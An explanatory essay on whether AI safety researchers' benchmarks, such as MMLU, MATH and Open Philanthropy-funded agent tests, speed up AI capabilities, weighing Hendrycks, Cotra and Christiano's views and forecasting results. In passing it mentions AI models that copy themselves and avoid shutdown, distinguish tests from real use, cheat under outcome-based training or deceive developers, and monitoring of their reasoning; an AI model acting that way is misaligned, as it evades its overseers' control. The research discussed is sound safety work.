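# Do Benchmarks Built or Funded by AI Safety Researchers Speed Up AI Capabilities?

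## Benchmarks, safety funders and the worry about speeding up AI

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Companies that build large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use the same scores to judge how fast the field is moving. Several of the best-known benchmarks came from people who think advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks, who now runs an AI safety nonprofit, led the teams that built MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. AI developers went on to compete for high scores on both.

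Some of the money for such tests has come from people with the same worry. On 10 November 2023, Ajeya Cotra announced in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, would pay researchers to build harder tests of what LLMs can do when they act on their own. Two months earlier, she had emailed the plan to 47 people who had worked full-time on AI risk for years and asked whether it would do more good than harm. "I expect this work to shorten timelines to superhuman AI," she wrote, though she thought the benefits outweighed the harm (reprinted in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, Cotra, 2023). Most of those who replied agreed with her, at least tentatively. By July 2024, Open Philanthropy had made $25 million in grants and closed the call.

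So a funder that feared powerful AI would arrive before anyone was ready for it paid for work that its own programme lead expected to make it arrive sooner. Whether that was a mistake depends on how much sooner, and on what people did with the information.

### What a benchmark consists of and how developers use it

Open Philanthropy asked applicants for a suite of tasks and the results of running at least one existing system on it. The slides for the funder's webinar, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, divide the suite into tasks, an environment in which the system works, and a scoring procedure. The environment hardly matters for an exam such as MMLU, where the system answers questions and a short program checks its answers against a key. It is very important for an LLM agent, a language model joined to a program that carries out the model's chosen actions, for instance in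 a browser or a terminal, and reports the results back. For example, WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, includes an instruction to cancel a particular order, which required building an online shop containing that order.

Agents are also harder to score. An agent may take hundreds of actions and get most of the way through a task before it fails. One early task suite for agents therefore had three grades (complete, partially complete and incomplete), with partial success defined separately for each task.

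A new benchmark comes with baseline results, which give later systems a score to beat. To produce them, the builders have to get reasonable performance out of an existing model, since a poorly designed agent would make the model look weaker than it is. Open Philanthropy refused to fund projects whose main aim was a better agent, but it accepted that some grantees might incidentally improve agent design while establishing their baselines. Some benchmarks, including MATH, also come with a training set of solved examples similar to the test questions, which gives developers a little material for training models as well as a way to test them.

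During training, a developer typically runs a battery of benchmarks on intermediate versions of a model. If a new mixture of training data raises the scores in a small trial, the team has a reason to use it in the large, expensive run; if not, the team tries something else. Researchers outside the companies test new methods in much the same way. ReAct, Toolformer and Reflexion, for example, are designs for getting LLMs to use tools or learn from their mistakes. Open Philanthropy listed them among the work it would not fund under the call, as examples of better agents validated on existing benchmarks. Benchmarks can be used in these ways even if their creators didn't intend it.

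Then comes the announcement. The developer prints its scores in a table beside those of its rivals, where customers, investors and journalists will see them. A high score is now worth money, which gives the developer a motive to improve whatever the test rewards. That may be a real ability, or it may be little more than familiarity with a certain style of question. (Test questions also find their way into training data by accident, and then the score overstates what the model can do.)

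Hendrycks and Mazeika, who build benchmarks for safety research, write in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that good benchmarks "concretize research goals, make them tractable, and spur large community research efforts." They offer this as advice to people who want more researchers working on safety. But the effect probably extends to capabilities such as mathematical reasoning, where a good test should also attract more research.

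Benchmarks also saturate, which means that the best systems answer nearly everything correctly and the remaining differences among their scores come from chance and mistakes in the answer key. The scores then no longer show which system is better. This can happen quickly. Open Philanthropy observed in 2023 that scores on several LLM benchmarks had recently jumped from below 10% to above 50%, and it asked applicants to look for designs on which scores would climb more smoothly. The usual remedy is a harder test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, even has a benchmark of unsolved problems in research mathematics, one of the subjects of its podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed*. Saturation is relevant to the worry about speed because saturated benchmarks keep needing to be replaced, and each replacement gives developers a new target as well as making it possible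 to compare systems again.

### Why acceleration counts as a cost

Acceleration means that AI systems reach a given level of capability sooner than they otherwise would. People who fear AI risk worry that this leaves less time to prepare, though they do not deny that it would also bring benefits sooner. Researchers need time to learn how to control powerful systems, and governments need time to write rules and build the bodies that enforce them. If the systems arrive sooner and this work does not speed up, less of it will be finished when it is needed. Cotra says that, other things being equal, acceleration is harmful "because we're not ready for very powerful AI systems."

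Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a reason to care about the early years in particular. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. They also point to the internet, whose designers paid little attention to security in its first protocols and which has been expensive to secure ever since. By this reasoning, losing a year now means losing a chance to improve decisions that take little effort to make and have lasting effects. The analogy is limited because developers retrain AI models from scratch far more often than anyone rebuilds the internet.

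The idea of weighing one kind of progress against another is older than LLMs. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that it is probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons. Although the phrase also appears in arguments for slowing AI, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because he thought it would help against other threats and humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. His principle therefore does not settle whether to slow AI down. Applying it to a benchmark means comparing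 how much the test speeds up AI systems with how much it speeds up the work of making them safe.

### Why some in the field doubt that it matters much

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) accepts that publishing tests and results can speed up AI. He thinks this does less harm than many of his colleagues suppose, and he supports part of his argument with numbers.

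If better information leads companies to invest in LLM agents earlier, they make the easy improvements now, and those improvements are no longer available later, when more money comes in. Later progress is then slower, which makes up for some of the lost time. Christiano guesses that speeding up AI by one day now through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, though he is sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also thinks a day in that later period is worth more than a day now, because researchers will have dangerous systems to study and policymakers respond to capabilities they can see. For technical work, he estimates that it is worth roughly twice as much.

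If *c* is the fraction of a lost day that is later regained and *v* is the relative value of a later day, the net effect of one day's acceleration, measured in present days, is *c* × *v* − 1. With *v* at 2, the net effect is zero if *c* is 0.5 and a gain of 0.8 days if *c* is 0.9. If *c* is 0, the whole day is lost. Christiano's range therefore runs from a loss to a gain, and nobody has measured *c* or *v*. He describes himself as ambivalent and would hesitate to speed up agents on purpose.

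Christiano notes that the fraction returned must average zero across all forms of progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings the outcome a day nearer. It is above zero only where investment is low now and can easily grow later. His figure for agents depends on the assumption that companies were spending very little on them compared with the billions going into larger models, which was truer in 2023 than it has been since. He also reports that others believe the opposite, that early progress builds momentum and causes more progress later. He thinks the last ten years of AI are evidence against this view but concedes that the issue is not straightforward.

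Christiano's other doubt doesn't depend on this arithmetic, and it seems stronger. The pace of AI depends on chips, money, trained engineers, commercial demand and research ideas, so most single contributions cannot have a giant effect. When people tell him how much particular products or papers sped up AI, their claims seem to him to add up to "way more than 100%" of the variation to be explained. Different people also tend to find the same ideas independently. Within two months of the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, several people had separately found that it could reason better if it wrote out its intermediate steps.

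The relevant measure for a benchmark is its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened if nobody had built it. If another group would have published a similar test six months later, the benchmark can have sped up AI capabilities by at most six months, and probably by much less. The same reasoning limits the benefits, because the benchmark also made its information available only six months earlier.

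### The people and organisations involved

The field is small, and the same names come up as builders, funders and critics of benchmarks.

Dan Hendrycks is executive director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. He also advises the AI developer xAI and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, according to his profile at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. His work was already used in mainstream AI before MMLU. His World Economic Forum profile credits him with GELU, a mathematical component used in BERT, GPT-3 and most other leading models.

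Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, advised Hendrycks's doctorate at UC Berkeley together with Dawn Song, and is a co-author of both MMLU and MATH.

Open Philanthropy funded the agent benchmarks of 2023 and had earlier supported Hendrycks through a fellowship. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), so the older name is correct for everything it did before then.

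Ajeya Cotra drafted most of the 2023 request and ran the survey about its risks. She led the funder's technical AI safety programme in 2024 and has since joined METR, according to her METR staff page.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests what AI agents can do without human help. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Cotra and Christiano are married, and Cotra said this was why ARC Evals could not apply for the 2023 funding. Christiano had a stake in the argument because he had backed the team from the start. He anticipates the suspicion that his reasons all conveniently support one side, and replies that he backed the team because he already held these views.

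### Three views

People who worry about advanced AI disagree about benchmarks. Hendrycks and Mazeika hold that safety researchers should leave it to the rest of the field to improve general capabilities, meaning abilities such as reasoning and coding that are useful across most tasks. Cotra and Christiano hold that a shared and accurate picture of what AI systems can do is worth some acceleration. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who answered Cotra's survey with "No idea", doubts that measurement will help much while nobody has a workable plan for when the results are alarming.

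## The view that safety work should avoid raising general capabilities

The most cautious of the three views is that people who work on AI safety should leave raising general capabilities to others. Hendrycks and Mazeika developed this view for researchers who invent new methods for building or training models. A model that improved only at forecasting the climate would not count as more generally capable.

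They start by observing that intelligence can help or harm. A more intelligent system avoids mistakes that a less intelligent one would make, but it can also do more damage if its goals are bad or if someone uses it maliciously. Similarly, knowledgeable and quick-witted people aren't necessarily honest or kind. So researchers can't conclude that they have made a system safer just because they made it more capable, even if some safety score went up.

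The view also depends on the premise that safety work needs time. According to *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, this would hold even if AI systems did most of the safety research, because the amount of time they had to do it would still matter.

### Capabilities externalities

Suppose a researcher wants to improve model A's score on a safety metric. One method produces model B, which scores higher but is no more capable than A, while another produces model C, which scores higher and is also more capable. Judged by the safety metric alone, B and C are equally successful. Hendrycks and Mazeika call C's added capability a capabilities externality, a side effect of work that aimed at something else. They prefer B because its effect on safety is clearer. They don't claim that capabilities are bad in themselves, and they expect humanity to need them eventually.

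In their view, much work done in the name of safety risks producing something like model C. One example is training language models on human preferences, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. The aim is a model that does what its users want. But users prefer smarter models, so a developer who trains on their preferences for summaries, answers and computer code is partly training for general ability. Similar feedback had already helped improve search engines and translation systems, and nobody thought of that as safety research. As an alternative, they suggest teaching models about lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, which carry much less information about how to do tasks well.

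Truthfulness is another example, and here the parts can be separated. A truthful model needs accuracy, or correct beliefs about the world. It also needs calibration, which means being right about 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure, and honesty, which means reporting what it believes. Raising accuracy makes a model more capable, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

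Hendrycks assessed many research areas in this way in a post he co-wrote for the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*. Even honesty research carries some risk, according to the post, because a good lie detector might uncover knowledge hidden in a model and let developers use it. Methods that stop a model from gaining more power than it needs would avoid this risk, but they would make the model somewhat less capable because they remove options. One criticism listed in the post is that such models would be worth less to buyers, and that an army at war would be especially unlikely to want one.

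### The safety-capabilities ratio and the two-step test

Safety scores also rise without safety researchers' help. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large, general dataset before it learns a particular task, made models both more accurate and more robust. Someone who makes a model more capable and then reports a better safety score may be reporting an improvement that would have happened anyway.

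Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask safety researchers to improve safety by more than it would have improved by default. They call this raising a "safety-capabilities ratio". Safety and capability scores have no common unit, so the phrase is loose, but they propose a concrete test. The researcher measures how much a method improves a safety metric and how much it improves a score that tends to rise with general capability, such as an agent's score in Atari video games or a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If safety rises and capability barely moves, the method has made differential progress. If both rise, the researcher has to work out whether safety rose by more than it usually does when capability rises that much. More cautious researchers can look for methods that have almost no effect on capabilities.

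Their worked example is anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike the model's training data. An ordinary ImageNet classifier assigns one of its categories to every picture, even one that fits none of them. An anomaly detector scores how unusual each picture is, so that a person or a backup system can step in when the score is high.

Researchers grade such detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, they vary the score above which the detector flags a picture as an anomaly, and plot the share of anomalies it flags against the share of ordinary pictures it flags. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary picture, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect detection.

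Hendrycks and Mazeika plot ImageNet models by accuracy and by AUROC, a measure of anomaly detection, and the more accurate models tend to detect anomalies better. A researcher can therefore improve anomaly detection just by building a more accurate classifier. But the trend line reaches only about 88% AUROC at 100% accuracy. On this trend, even a classifier that never mislabelled an ordinary photograph would rate an ordinary image as more anomalous than a real anomaly in about one pair out of eight. Doing better requires a method that lifts models above the line, and the plot includes one that does so without making the classifier much more accurate.

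Suppose, for example, that the trend line rises by half a point of AUROC for every point of accuracy. A method that adds four points of accuracy and two of AUROC has improved anomaly detection only as much as the extra accuracy would by itself. If a method adds two points of AUROC without changing accuracy, the whole gain is beyond the trend. In general, if a method changes the safety score by Δ*s* and the capability score by Δ*c*, and the slope of the trend line is *b*, the differential gain is Δ*s* − *b*Δ*c*.

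The 88% figure is an extrapolation, and the trend might not continue that far. The distinction would still hold, because a researcher can find a better way to detect anomalies with a finished classifier without changing the classifier itself. A more serious limitation is that the test measures only the two scores. A method might also change how much computing power or data a model needs, which could matter as much to developers as a few points of accuracy.

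### Objections to the view

One objection to this view is that some safety problems may appear only in very capable systems, so safety researchers may have to help build such systems to study them. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can already work on plenty of neglected safety problems, while general capabilities are not neglected at all. Safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build more capable systems and then study those. This seems right as long as such problems remain. Defenders of the view concede that if they ever ran out, there would be more reason to accept safety work that also raises general capabilities to some extent.

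A company might also argue that it should race to build powerful AI first because its motives are better than its competitors'. Hendrycks and Mazeika strongly doubt that anyone could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even a company that could might reduce risk more by putting the resources into safety research.

A harder objection is that a safety method can speed up AI development without raising capabilities. Customers are more willing to use a system they trust, so the method can bring in money and hasten the next model. Defenders of the view accept this but consider the effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They add that a rule against speeding up AI in any way would forbid even discussing its dangers, since that also attracts attention and investment. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the rule to acceleration that shows up in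 capability scores.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, rejects the distinction. In an early 2023 interview, reproduced in *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he said of capabilities and alignment that "they're almost the same thing", because progress on each had helped the other. Christiano thought this missed the point, and wrote in an online comment on the interview that what matters is how safe a system is when it reaches a given level of capability. He argued that if very smart systems will turn out to be safe, reaching them sooner doesn't save anyone, because the weaker systems before them weren't going to kill anyone.

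Christiano nevertheless thought safety researchers should not try to avoid every capabilities externality. Companies avoid using AI in many products because it is unreliable and confidently states falsehoods. Fixing these problems makes AI both safer and more useful, and a rule against such work would rule out realistic approaches to safety for the sake of small delays. Defenders answer that raising AI's commercial value is different from making it more generally capable. That is true, but money also speeds up AI, which brings back the earlier problem.

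Christiano proposed subtracting instead of dividing. A project's score would be its contribution to safety minus *X* times its acceleration, where *X* is the number of units of safety needed to offset one unit of acceleration. A project that yields 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration would score 10 − *X*, and one that yields 1 unit of safety and no acceleration would score 1, so the first is better whenever *X* is below 9. Dividing safety by acceleration would always rank the second project higher, however little safety it yielded, because its denominator is zero. Subtraction makes more sense for choosing projects, though it requires an estimate of *X*.

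Much then depends on how large the accelerations are. Christiano guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He thought that adding a tenth more people to capabilities work might speed it up by only 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and progress also depends heavily on computing power. These are one person's guesses. In a passage about training on human preferences, he also writes that "incidental capabilities progress from safety research is a small part of total progress".

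*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes that passage and disputes it, arguing that the downsides are much larger than they appear. Its reasoning is that progress often looks exponential for a while, and on such a curve a small push now grows into a large difference later. This is true of the absolute gap in capability, but not of how much sooner systems reach a given threshold. If capability doubles every year, a 5% improvement today leaves systems 5% more capable at every later date, so they reach any threshold, however distant, log₂(1.05) years sooner, or about 26 days. An early push would save more time than that only if growth were faster than exponential or the push brought in investment that wouldn't otherwise have come.

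Defenders of the strict rule think that something like this has already happened. OpenAI's alignment researchers helped to create InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences to follow instructions. In their view, this brought ChatGPT forward considerably, which made Google compete harder and drew billions of dollars into AI. Christiano attributed the excitement mainly to OpenAI's decision to let the public use ChatGPT for free. Anthropic, a rival developer, had trained a very similar system well before and used it for research without attracting much notice. If that is right, most of the acceleration came from the release and could have been avoided without giving up the research. But a method that makes a popular product possible gives a company a reason to release one, so the effects of the research and the release are hard to separate completely.

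The best argument for the strict rule, which doesn't depend on that history, is that a rule of keeping capability gains close to zero is harder to bend than an instruction to weigh each case. This matters because researchers work under competitive pressure and have their own reasons to overrate the safety value of what they already want to do. The drawback is that the rule excludes some safety work. According to one rough estimate from opponents of the rule, giving up 30% of possible safety topics would be at least two to four times worse than cutting all safety work by 30%, partly because people would crowd into the remaining topics.

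Critics also dispute whether "advancing capabilities" is a useful category. They complain that people apply the phrase to anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, and that safety researchers disagree about which work it covers. One critic compares demanding zero externalities to demanding that renewable energy researchers emit no carbon. Defenders reply that the category has a core of skills, such as reasoning, planning and prediction, that carry over to most tasks, and that measurement can settle many of the doubtful cases. For example, work on making image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them has mostly failed to raise accuracy on ordinary images and sometimes lowers it. Defenders argue that if such work ever became the best way to raise accuracy, many capabilities researchers would take it up and safety researchers should move on to something else.

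This answer works well for image classifiers. It is less convincing for chatbots, because the defenders' list of general capabilities also includes helpfulness and informativeness, and almost anything that makes a chatbot better to use could count as either.

### Applying the test to a benchmark

The two-step test compares a model before and after someone applies a method to it. Releasing a benchmark doesn't change any model. Its effect comes later, when other people decide to work on what it measures and sometimes find methods that raise the score. Running the second step on the day a benchmark came out would give a capabilities externality of zero, even for a benchmark that later redirected a whole field.

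Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend benchmarks to safety researchers because benchmarks attract research. They also say a problem is more likely to be tractable once it has a measurable benchmark and people are making progress on it. Neither point is specific to safety, so a test of mathematical reasoning such as Hendrycks's own MATH should help advance the kind of general capability they would leave to others.

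One can adapt the test to benchmarks by asking what it takes to score well. If the easiest way to a higher score is to build a generally more capable model, the benchmark gives developers a reason to build something like model C. Researchers can check this by measuring how closely scores on the benchmark track general capability across existing models. This shows what kind of work the benchmark encourages, but not how much of it. A benchmark that tracks general capability perfectly could still do no harm if nobody used it or if developers already had several like it.

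The view also gives safety researchers a reason to want good capability benchmarks, since the second step is impossible without them. ImageNet accuracy and Atari scores could serve as capability measures in 2022, but a language model needs a broader test, and that test needs a replacement when it saturates. Safety researchers don't necessarily have to build the replacements themselves, because under the division of labour that Hendrycks and Mazeika propose, they could use benchmarks from capabilities researchers, provided that these are good enough and arrive in time.

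They advise researchers to consider how neglected a problem is, because one more person changes little where many already work. This is part of their case for staying out of capabilities research, but it also means that a safety researcher who joins in will probably not speed it up much. Likewise, a benchmark for an ability that developers already measure well will probably have little effect. A benchmark that gives developers their first usable measure of an ability could have a much larger effect, because it can bring in people who had no good way to tell whether they were making progress.

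## The view that better measurement is worth some acceleration

Few tests of LLM agents existed in 2023, so the benchmarks that Cotra wanted to fund were likely to be among those that give developers their first usable measure of an ability. She expected them to speed up AI and supported them anyway. Her argument has five premises:

1. Experts disagree widely about what AI systems will soon be able to do.
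2. Existing benchmarks cannot settle the disagreement.
3. Harder and more realistic benchmarks would bring experts closer to agreement.
4. Agreement would make it possible to adopt rules that take effect when AI systems reach measured levels of capability.
5. The benefit of this outweighs the harm from acceleration.

### Why Cotra wanted harder tests

Open Philanthropy's request for agent benchmarks begins with experts' disagreement about how capable LLM agents would become. Some predicted that agents would outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others thought the approach would stall. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, claimed that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away.

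The best policy depends on which side is right. If agents will soon outperform people at nearly everything, they could cause a catastrophe, and according to the request, even a worldwide ban on developing the most advanced LLMs could be warranted. If the fears rest on hype, the same ban would be a huge overreach. Cotra hoped for precautions that depend on measured capabilities instead of forecasts. For example, a developer might have to protect its models from theft once they could carry out a serious cyberattack. People who disagree about when that will happen could still accept the rule, because it would demand little of developers if the sceptics are right. But they would have to agree on which test result should trigger it.

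The benchmarks of the time were poorly suited to this. MMLU and MATH consist of self-contained questions, and most of the few tests for agents used games or simple errands on the web. An agent could do all of these perfectly and observers would still be unsure how close it was to doing someone's job. Psychologists would say that such tests lack construct validity, meaning that the scores don't closely reflect what the tests are meant to measure, which here was how much impact agents would soon have on the real world. Cotra wanted tests on which a high score would worry a sceptic and a low score would reassure someone who feared an imminent catastrophe.

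### The evidence from forecasters

Her main evidence came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts on those threats, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a median chance of 7.5% that it would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.01% for the least worried third. Yet both groups expected the best scores by 2030 to be about 87% on MATH and 89% on MMLU.

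A result favours one view over another only if it is more likely under one than the other. If both groups expect a score of 87% on MATH, that score gives neither group a reason to move towards the other's view.

AI systems passed both marks years early. Google reported 90% on MMLU for its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023, using 32 sampled answers to each question, and OpenAI reported about 95% on MATH for its o1 model in September 2024. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given the eventual outcomes a probability of only 9.3% on MATH and 7.2% on MMLU, while experts had given them 21.4% and 25%. But participants who forecast more accurately in the short run were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks than the others. The two benchmarks showed that AI was improving faster than expected, which is useful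 to anyone preparing for it, but they did little to show which group was right about the long-term risks.

In a follow-up study in April and May 2023, a concerned group and a sceptical group disagreed about the chance that ARC Evals, or a similar project, would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down when operating in the wild. The concerned group's median estimate was 28.3%, and the sceptics' was 1%.

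An alarming result would be far more informative than a reassuring one. Suppose an onlooker initially trusts both groups equally. If ARC Evals reached that conclusion, the odds that the concerned group had the more accurate view would rise from 1:1 to 28.3:1, or about 97%. If it didn't, the odds would move to only about 1.4:1 in the sceptics' favour (99% divided by 71.7%), because both groups had thought this outcome more likely.

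Open Philanthropy cited this question about ARC Evals as preliminary evidence that harder, more realistic tests can change people's minds. The full findings, published later in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, are less encouraging. The study's 22 participants, 11 concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptical of it, spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions whose answers would change their views. Over that time, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The ARC Evals question was among the best they found, but the participants' own estimates implied that its answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average.

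One of the study's illustrations shows why the expected change is so small. A sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and thinks a warning event has a 20% chance of happening. The sceptic would raise the risk estimate to 3.37% if the event happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't, which averages out at 1% (0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41). This is a fairly informative question by the study's standards, yet even if the event happened, the sceptic's estimate would still be far below 20%.

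Much of the disagreement was also about what would happen after AI became very capable, rather than whether it would. Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A benchmark can show that a very capable system has arrived, but not how long people will remain in charge afterwards.

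The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theoretical arguments, while progress in many ordinary AI capabilities seemed unlikely to change either group's views much. This favours testing whether an agent can copy itself or evade shutdown over writing a harder version of MMLU. It gives less support to the hope that any difficult, realistic benchmark would bring agreement. However, the study was small and took place before agents were very useful. Open Philanthropy funded it and helped recruit people for the concerned group.

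### Christiano's separate argument

Christiano's argument depends less on persuading sceptics. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he argues that people who underestimate AI make mistakes even when they mean to be careful. A company may spend too little on security because it doesn't realise how much harm a stolen model could do, or trust a safety test because it wrongly assumes the model can't distinguish the test from real use. Governments respond mainly to dangers they can see. He believes that a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the acceleration it causes.

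He thinks this partly because the information mostly helps people outside the field. Engineers who work with LLMs every day already know roughly what they can do, so a published result teaches them less than it teaches a policymaker. The people most eager to build larger models are also short of computing power and trained staff, so making others equally eager would speed up progress less and less.

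This argument is convincing about engineers but less so about investors, who are outsiders too. A result that alarms a minister may also persuade an investor that the technology works. Christiano thinks most of the acceleration comes through increased interest and investment. The extra money worries him less because he expects early investment to make later progress slower. He thinks the world would have been safer if developers had somehow trained GPT-4 for $250 million in 2012, because they would have found it much harder to keep increasing their spending after that.

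Another reason Christiano thought faster progress on agents might do little harm was that agents seemed to him an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. AutoGPT, a popular agent program of 2023, had a language model break a goal into smaller steps and carry them out one at a time. The steps were in ordinary language that people could read, and the model chose each one by estimating what people would approve of. Christiano contrasted this with training one large model on the final result alone, which rewards whatever raises the score, including cheating. An agent might also reach a given level of ability with a weaker model inside it, and he thought weaker models were less likely to deceive their developers.

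He therefore had two independent reasons to accept the publication of tests for agents. One was that information about capabilities is worth having even if it speeds up AI, and the other was that speeding up this kind of AI isn't very harmful.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disputed the second reason in the comments. He expected developers to get better agents by training them end to end with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. He thought this would make the agents' reasoning hard to inspect. Christiano replied that such training would probably improve agents only marginally. He also predicted that models that reasoned step by step and used tools would increasingly outperform models that answered immediately, and that humans would still be able to understand the steps at least superficially.

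Habryka was closer to the truth about training. By 2026, Cotra attributed AI's strength at coding to developers' ability to train a model on whether its code ran, the kind of training Christiano had expected to matter little. Christiano's prediction about step-by-step reasoning has done better, since models still write out reasoning that people can read and monitor. But readable steps are less reassuring when training rewards the outcome, because it no longer selects steps only by whether people would approve of them. The case for agents as a safe design is therefore weaker than it was in 2023. Christiano's case for informing people doesn't depend on that argument, and Habryka agreed that sharing information about capabilities was probably good overall.

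### How Cotra's premises have fared

The older benchmarks did fail to settle the dispute. MMLU has saturated, as Understanding AI notes, and experts still disagree widely. Rob Wiblin said in an 80,000 Hours interview with Cotra, published in 2026, that informed people's forecasts of AI's peak effect on economic growth ranged from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to growth of more than 1,000% a year. Cotra thinks the two sides start from different histories. Those who expect little change point out that growth stayed near 2% a year while electricity, cars and computers spread, while those who expect a lot of change look back 10,000 years and see growth speeding up. Benchmark scores can't show which history is the better guide to AI's effect on growth.

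Harder tests have changed some minds, including Cotra's. METR rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time. In January 2026, the best model on METR's tests had a time horizon of around five hours, and Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The next month, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra called her month-old forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December.

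But she had already expected fast progress, so her change of mind did not bring the two sides closer. The test was also running out of difficult tasks. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even an expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. A sceptic can accept these scores and still reject what others infer from them. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the same trend, raises the possibility that systems could saturate such benchmarks without reaching general human-level ability.

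Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to transform the economy gradually, over decades, is the kind of sceptic Cotra hoped to persuade. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit* (2025), he and Cotra discussed what would change his mind. He would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. A realistic benchmark could test for that. He would also change many of his views if AI companies' internal records showed AI systems leading teams and handling large sums of money, but no benchmark could supply those records. This partly supports Cotra's hope, though only for tests much closer to ordinary work than most that existed in 2023.

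The question about self-copying models remains open until 2030. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, when progress is easy to check. The agents did much worse at tasks that required stealth or anticipating an adversary, skills an AI system would probably need to avoid being shut down.

Cotra's last two premises are harder to test. Agreement helps only if governments and companies act on it. Nobody has measured both the benefits of better information and the acceleration it caused, so her conclusion that the benefits are larger is still a judgement.

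### What Cotra thinks of benchmarks now

In the 2026 interview, Cotra still wanted better measurement but expected much less from benchmarks. She called them the easiest kind of evidence to collect and the least informative. She said they consistently overestimate what AI can do in practice, because their tasks are neat and self-contained while real work is messy. They also saturate, and even a perfect score on every benchmark then available would not have convinced her that a system could take over the world.

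Cotra would rather see more randomised trials, which compare people working with and without AI. METR ran one with software developers and found that AI tools slowed them down. She didn't expect that result to last, but she thought it was a useful check on the impression that benchmark scores give. She would also like AI companies to report how much of their code AI both writes and reviews, which would show how much authority they are giving their systems. The clearest sign would be a company's researchers making discoveries faster than before.

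For disagreements about the future, she favours asking a panel of experts and forecasters for specific predictions, having them explain how their predictions fit their wider views, and checking over time who was right. She thinks this might be the most flexible tool. It also uses what the tournament showed, since the organisers can look for questions on which the two sides expect different answers.

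Benchmarks still have a role in Cotra's proposals, but a smaller one. Companies usually publish scores when they release a model, so outsiders may not know about a more capable one that a company is using internally. Cotra wants companies to publish their best internal scores every three months, whether or not they have released anything. Companies already treat benchmark scores as safe to share, whereas data on internal use could help competitors or embarrass the company.

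This change of emphasis also affects the risk of acceleration. A developer can run a benchmark on every intermediate version of a model, but not a trial that takes months and needs human participants, so a trial helps less in building the next version. A trial with impressive results could still attract investment.

But Cotra's preferred measures tend to be slower. She described faster discovery inside a company as "a very late but also very clear signal", and by then AI might already be speeding up its own development. Earlier signs are easier for sceptics to dismiss as unrealistic. After the Opus 4.6 result, she put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 at around 10%, and said that for the first time she saw no solid trend to rule it out.

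## The view that measurement helps little without a plan to act on it

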